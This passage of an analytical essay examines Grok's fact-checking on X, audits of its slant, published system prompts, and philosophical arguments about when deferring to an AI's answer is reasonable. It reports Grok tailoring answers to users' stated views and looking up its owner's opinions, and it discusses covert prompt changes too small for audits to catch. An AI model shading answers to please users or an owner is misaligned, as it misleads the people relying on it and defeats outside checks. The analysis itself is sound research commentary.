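The change in May was easy to spot because Grok brought up South Africa when people had asked about something else. An instruction that affected only relevant answers would be much harder to notice. If it lowered the share of disputed posts that Grok calls true from 50 to 47 per cent, no single verdict would look odd. A researcher comparing random samples from before and after would need about 4,350 verdicts in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

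A slant in Grok's answers also matters more if both sides accept it as a judge. A partisan newspaper mostly reaches readers who already agree with it, whereas people on opposite sides of an argument can both appeal to Grok. A Democrat might find Grok especially useful to cite, because a verdict against a Republican post is harder to dismiss when it comes from a company whose owner has backed Trump. But this is an inference about how people argue. Wack and Warren did not observe whether anyone believed the answers they received, and Democrats' preference for Perplexity suggests that many people already choose a judge by party.

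Grok may give the two sides of a dispute different answers. Timoneda also asked about climate change. Grok 4.3's answers scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when users had revealed nothing about themselves, but 6.8 when users were strong sceptics. Two people who each consulted Grok privately could both come away believing that its answers supported their view.

Publicity can undo much of this influence. Warnings that ChatGPT favoured the other party made it less persuasive, and Grok's name seems to act as a similar warning for some people because they know who owns it. Such a reputation may not match the model's answers. In a survey described in *AI's Political Architecture*, Americans judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. Someone who distrusts Grok because of Musk may avoid being misled by a slanted answer, but may also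 reject an accurate one.

### The case for a fast and accurate judge

Grok answers questions that other fact-checkers never reach. On the posts that Wack and Warren studied, it gave about thirty answers for every post on which X displayed a Community Note, and half of the displayed notes appeared more than seven hours after the first question to Grok. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that the notes missed about 93 per cent of the false midterm election claims examined by the research company NewsGuard.

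Grok also gives verdicts of "true" on claims that people doubt, which professional fact-checkers seldom do. Wack and Warren examined about 116,000 verdicts from 39 organisations, and only 8 per cent were "true". But people can be misinformed by rejecting facts as well as by believing falsehoods, and Grok rated about half of the posts that X users questioned as accurate.

If such a system is usually right, and corrects Democrats and Republicans alike, people who defer to it will on average know more. The survey experiment by Renault and colleagues supports this, since the bots' fact-checks made beliefs more accurate. In a test by NPR and NewsGuard, other popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and repeated them less often than search engines did (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

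The record is worse for breaking news, when people have the fewest other sources. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of the war in June 2025 and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting verdicts. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots had given it misinformation about fake images and false claims, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction. Indicator accepts that Grok's verdicts may be right more often than wrong overall, but advises against trusting it on a single fast-moving story.

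Even if Grok is accurate on average, that does not settle who should control it. The more often Grok is right, the more reason people have to stop checking it, and the more an owner could gain by changing its answers on a few subjects. This would matter less if people still had other judges to compare it with, but volunteers wrote, requested and rated fewer Community Notes in the three months after Grok's launch than earlier trends predicted, according to a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that Indicator describes. Renault and colleagues also suspect that Grok is replacing the notes, though they could not show that it caused the decline. Bobek and colleagues found no sign of replacement on individual posts, where the number of questions to Grok did not predict whether anyone wrote a note.

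### What published instructions reveal

X publishes the code that decides which Community Notes to display, so anyone can read it and object. Wack and Warren found that one setting in the code blocks any note defending a post as accurate. Volunteers had written 2,981 such notes on the posts Wack and Warren studied, and X displayed none of them. The code treats every contributor alike but still allows only one kind of verdict to appear.

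xAI now publishes prompts for Grok on the software site GitHub, including those for the bot on X. Outsiders can compare versions, which is how Willison could quote the exact sentence that the company added after the searches for Musk's posts. The incident with the antisemitic posts showed the weakness of this arrangement. Readers could see only what xAI had chosen to upload, and the instruction it later blamed was missing. Willison suggested publishing every new prompt automatically as it goes into use.

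Even a complete set of prompts would not fully explain Grok's behavior, because the effect of an instruction depends on the model's training, which the prompts do not describe. If xAI's explanation is right, nobody had told Grok 4 to look up Musk's opinions, so a careful reader of its instructions would not have predicted that it would. Willison also quotes a reader, Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt change could fully explain the antisemitic posts, because the same change would not have pushed other companies' models so far.

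The wording can also reassure people without informing them. One version of Grok 4's prompt, reprinted in *Don't Change My View* (2025), allowed the model to resist users' demands for a partisan answer and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. Whether it succeeded depended on what the model treated as non-partisan.

### What audits reveal

Independent auditors can test the answers directly, without relying on the company's account of its instructions. Timoneda's comparison did this, but it worked only because he had saved answers from Grok 3, which nobody can query now. An audit that begins after people become suspicious may have no earlier answers to compare with the current ones.

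In the first version of their paper, Renault and colleagues found that the versions of Grok that xAI offers to software developers agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. An auditor who tested only the developer versions could therefore overestimate how often the bot on X agrees with fact-checkers.

An audit can show that a system has changed or that it treats two groups of users differently, but not why, as Timoneda acknowledged about Grok. It also cannot show which answer is correct on a question such as abortion, where people disagree about values. To judge factual claims, auditors need their own standard, and professional fact-checkers often disagree.

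Grok's replies on X are easier to study than private chatbot conversations because anyone can collect them. Indicator runs a public dashboard that lists the posts people most often ask Grok to check, with its typical reply to each. But these posts change from day to day, so a shift in Grok's verdicts could come from a change in the posts. To rule that out, someone would have to ask the bot on X about the same set of claims at regular intervals and keep the answers, starting before there was any reason for suspicion.

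## When it is reasonable to defer to an AI's answer

Auditors can compare thousands of Grok's answers, but someone with a question usually has to decide whether to believe a single one. The experiments on labels and conversations help explain what makes people believe an AI, but they do not settle whether people should believe it.

Deference is reasonable when the source is reliable on the question and the person has evidence of that. One condition can hold without the other. If a tenant trusts a reliable chatbot only because its logo looks official, she is right by luck. If she relies on a careful published test that happened to miss the chatbot's weakness in housing law, she is reasonable but may be wrong. Neither condition held in the Horizon cases, where the courts presumed that a faulty system worked without asking for evidence that it did.

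### What a missing motive is worth

An AI's impersonality is a reason to defer to it only as evidence of reliability. A source with no motive to deceive lacks one common cause of false answers. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, cites the historian Steven Shapin's finding that people in seventeenth-century English science took a gentleman's word partly because he was free of the economic pressure that might tempt a merchant or labourer to lie. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, mentions that AI systems are attractive for a similar reason, since they have no career or income to protect.

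The value of this evidence depends on how many errors come from motives. Suppose the tenant's friend, a landlord, is wrong about deposits 20 per cent of the time: 15 per cent through ignorance and 5 per cent through sympathy with other landlords. A chatbot with the same knowledge and no such sympathy would be wrong 15 per cent of the time. But if the chatbot knew less and was wrong 22 per cent of the time, the tenant would do better to believe her friend.

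Even a chatbot with no motive can have a slant from its training text or its operator's instructions. Similarly, a seventeenth-century gentleman who needed nobody's money could still share the prejudices of his class.

### Reading an instrument or trusting a speaker

Philosophers disagree about whether believing an AI is more like reading a thermometer or taking a friend's word, and the answer could affect how much evidence the tenant needs. In its summary of Billy Wheeler's work, *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) reports that some philosophers think the social bonds between people entitle a listener to believe a speaker without further positive reason. If a chatbot counts as a speaker, the tenant may believe it until something seems wrong, but if it is an instrument, she first needs some reason to think it works.

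Freiman gives three reasons why most theories of testimony exclude machines: a machine does not intend to tell anyone anything, nobody can hold it responsible for the truth of its output, and it can fail people but not betray them. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes a similar problem in research, where scientists are supposed to trust only those who can answer for their actions.

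Freiman accepts these differences but thinks that the comparison with instruments is also inadequate, because a chatbot, unlike a gauge, produces statements. He proposes the term "AI-testimony" for claims that an AI generates without direct human involvement and that people experience much as they would a person's words. A recorded station announcement does not qualify, because a person composed it. Responsibility for AI-testimony remains with the people and organisations behind the system, although it may be hard to divide among them.

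As Bell explains in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), Rico Hauswald's *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) counts something as an authority if it indicates the truth strongly enough that a person should believe what it indicates. An AI can meet this definition without having beliefs or intentions. Bell objects that this reduces authority to reliability, since a tree's rings would then be an authority on its age. The objection gives no reason to doubt the rings, however, and it matters only if an authority has to offer something besides reliability, such as understanding.

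Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that an AI cannot be an expert, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. However, they allow that a person who makes proper use of an accurate system can form a hybrid with it that may be both an expert and an authority. On this view, the tenant should look for a housing adviser who uses AI well rather than an expert chatbot.

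Others doubt that we have to choose between comparing AI to instruments and comparing it to experts. Duede argues that the usual reasons for trusting either don't explain when scientists may rely on deep learning, the technique behind current language models. *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) defends the comparison with experts against the philosopher Eloïse Boisseau. It argues that the comparison was meant only to show that AI could be a source of authority and trust, and that a system might be both an instrument and an expert.

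Bell complains that new definitions do little to help people choose between two AI systems. He suggests treating an AI like a human witness, unless a difference between AIs and humans matters to the question. The tenant could then compare two chatbots as she would two lawyers, by their past accuracy, their known biases and whether other sources agree with them.

This is sensible advice, but it does not justify believing a chatbot by default. People can trust a stranger by default because strangers usually mean what they say and face consequences if they lie, but neither reason applies to a chatbot. She therefore needs evidence first, as the instrument view holds, though the usual way of testing an instrument works badly for chatbots.

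### A thermometer that answers anything

When a chatbot is right about deposits, that is little evidence that it will be right about diets or medieval history. A thermometer, by contrast, measures only one quantity, so someone who has checked it in melting ice and boiling water can reasonably trust it at the temperatures in between.

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) calls this kind of check calibration. A reader tests a source on what she already knows and then trusts it on what she doesn't. This works with most sources because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where hers did. In 2023, Magnus tried it on ChatGPT 3.5 with the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a term that appears in only a handful of philosophy papers. When Magnus asked about the thesis directly, the chatbot replied that it had no information. When Magnus first asked about a related and much-discussed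 argument, the chatbot often described that argument well and then gave a false account of the thesis. One answer credited the thesis to Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, though it is named after neither of them.

Expert style and plausibility are also limited checks on an AI's answer. A person who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, but a chatbot can produce the style without the knowledge. Rejecting absurd answers still leaves plausible ones that may be guesses.

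ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and many current chatbots can look things up. Magnus also claims, more generally, that a chatbot could never be an authority because it represents only language and not the world that language describes. Even if that is true, people could still have good reason to believe a chatbot's answers. If a system has answered thousands of questions about tenancy law correctly, that record is evidence that its next answer will be correct, however the system works. Patients trust doctors too, though they seldom understand how their doctors reach a diagnosis. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, discusses a dispute on this point between two philosophers, Baron and Fan. Baron thinks a good record can justify trust in a system nobody can explain, while Fan thinks the system's opacity rules out trust. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

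### How often models guess

A good record supports deferring to an AI only if it covers the same model and the same subject. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult questions in six fields, including law and health. The models could not search the web and were told to answer only if they were confident. Models from three different companies led in the six fields, so the best model for a medical question may not be the best for a legal one. General ability was also a poor guide, since some models that did well on other tests often guessed wrongly on this one.

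The researchers, who work at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, also measured how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not know the right one. They call this the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + refusals to answer)

The rates still differ widely between leading models. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 per cent on the same test for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gave rates of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

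The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to answer correctly, so a rate of 59 per cent does not mean that 59 per cent of all its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 questions in 100 correctly, one with a rate of 59 per cent and the other with a rate of 4 per cent. On the remaining 40 questions, the first gives about 24 wrong answers and the second about 2. Leaving aside partly correct answers, an answer from the first model is right 72 per cent of the time and one from the second 97 per cent. A user therefore has far better reason to believe an answer from the second model, even though both models answer the same number of questions correctly.

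However, a low rate is not by itself enough reason to defer to a model's answer. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26 per cent and GPT-5 at high effort 81 per cent, but Haiku answered only 16 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 39 per cent for GPT-5. By the same calculation, an answer from either model was right only a little over 40 per cent of the time. Haiku's rate was lower because it declined to answer far more often.

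Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only a specialist was likely to answer, so these figures greatly overstate the risk for an ordinary question about a deposit, particularly if the chatbot looks up the law. But they show that "AI" is too broad a category to trust or distrust as a whole. The tenant needs to know how her chatbot performs on housing law where she lives, and she may have to check again after an update.

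She can also test for partiality by asking the same question in a new conversation as if she were the landlord. If the two answers conflict, she should not rely on either. If they match, the chatbot is probably not just siding with whoever asks, but both answers could still be wrong.

### Eleven people and one model

Deferring to an AI can make a group less accurate even when each member has good reason to defer. Suppose a committee of eleven decides yes-or-no questions by majority vote. Each member is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, meaning one member's error doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is then right about 92 per cent of the time, because six or more members are seldom wrong on the same question.

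Suppose all eleven consult the same model, which is right 85 per cent of the time, and repeat its answer. Each member's accuracy rises from 70 to 85 per cent, but the committee's falls from 92 to 85. The committee is now wrong almost twice as often because every member repeats the model's mistakes.

The result depends on how many members repeat the model and how many still judge for themselves:

| Members who repeat the model's answer | Majority is right |
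|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2% |
| 2 | 93.8% |
| 3 | 92.3% |
| 4 | 89.6% |
| 5 | 86.7% |
| 6 or more | 85.0% |

The committee does best when one or two members follow the model, since it gains a better-informed vote and keeps most of its independent ones. Once six of the eleven members follow the model, they always form a majority, and the other five votes can't change the result. Members could avoid this by writing down their own answers before anyone consults the model.

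The example favours human judgement by assuming that people's mistakes are independent. Committee members who trained at the same university or read the same newspaper may already share many errors, in which case sharing a model would reduce the committee's accuracy less. If the model were right more than about 92 per cent of the time, the whole committee would do better to repeat its answer than to vote independently.

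Using different models would help if their mistakes were independent. If eleven such models were each right 85 per cent of the time, the majority would be right 99.7 per cent of the time. Grok and Perplexity sometimes gave opposite verdicts on the same post, so they did not make all the same mistakes, and Magnus may be too pessimistic in thinking that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one. But models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses.

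None of this gives the tenant a reason to ignore a good chatbot when she is deciding only for herself. The loss arises when people pool their answers, as juries and scientific reviewers do, and count copies of one opinion as separate support for it.

### Refusing a better source

Caution can also lead to errors, because someone who rejects a more reliable source will be wrong more often, like the forecasters who bet on their own predictions after seeing a better model make mistakes. Philosophers such as Linda Zagzebski use this point to defend preemption, the view that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. Lange considers the same argument for AI.

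Suppose the tenant answers yes-or-no questions about housing correctly 70 per cent of the time and the chatbot 85 per cent, again with independent errors. If she always follows the chatbot, she is right 85 per cent of the time. If she keeps her own answer whenever they disagree, she is right 70 per cent of the time, so asking gains her nothing. If she tosses a coin to settle each disagreement, she is right 77.5 per cent of the time, which is still less often than if she always followed the chatbot.

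Her own judgement is still useful, however, because she can compare it with the chatbot's answer to see when that answer is less reliable. When she and the chatbot agree, they are right 93 per cent of the time, but when they disagree, the chatbot is right only 71 per cent of the time. She should still prefer its answer if she has to choose, but a disagreement gives her a good reason to call a housing adviser before giving up her deposit.

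This supports Lange's reply to the argument for preemption, which is that an AI's answer should count as a strong reason among others. Lange would have people defer to a system of proven reliability unless one of four things is true:

- The question lies outside the area in which anyone has validated the system. The tenant might live in Scotland and be using a system tested only on English law.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
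- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- She has reasons of her own that the system probably did not consider, such as an inventory that lists the worktop as already due for replacement.

If none of these applies, she defers, so in practice Lange's view is closer to preemption than it first appears. The fourth exception is also easy to abuse, because people who overrate their own judgement can nearly always find something the system might have missed. Lange suggests giving the system the missing information and asking again. That would work well with the inventory, but a chatbot that tends to agree with its users may change its answer just as readily when their reason is bad.

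Lange's strongest argument for keeping one's own judgement is that a doctor who always accepts an AI's diagnosis may gradually lose the skill to notice when it is wrong. The doctor's accuracy would not suffer at first, and might even rise, so the loss might not show in the results until the AI was used on an unfamiliar kind of patient.

Few current AI systems easily meet Lange's standard, which requires sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to detect problems. Specialised tools come closest, such as medical-imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical tests and let doctors question an odd result. These tools are much more like thermometers than general chatbots are, because each performs a single task and people can check how well it does so.
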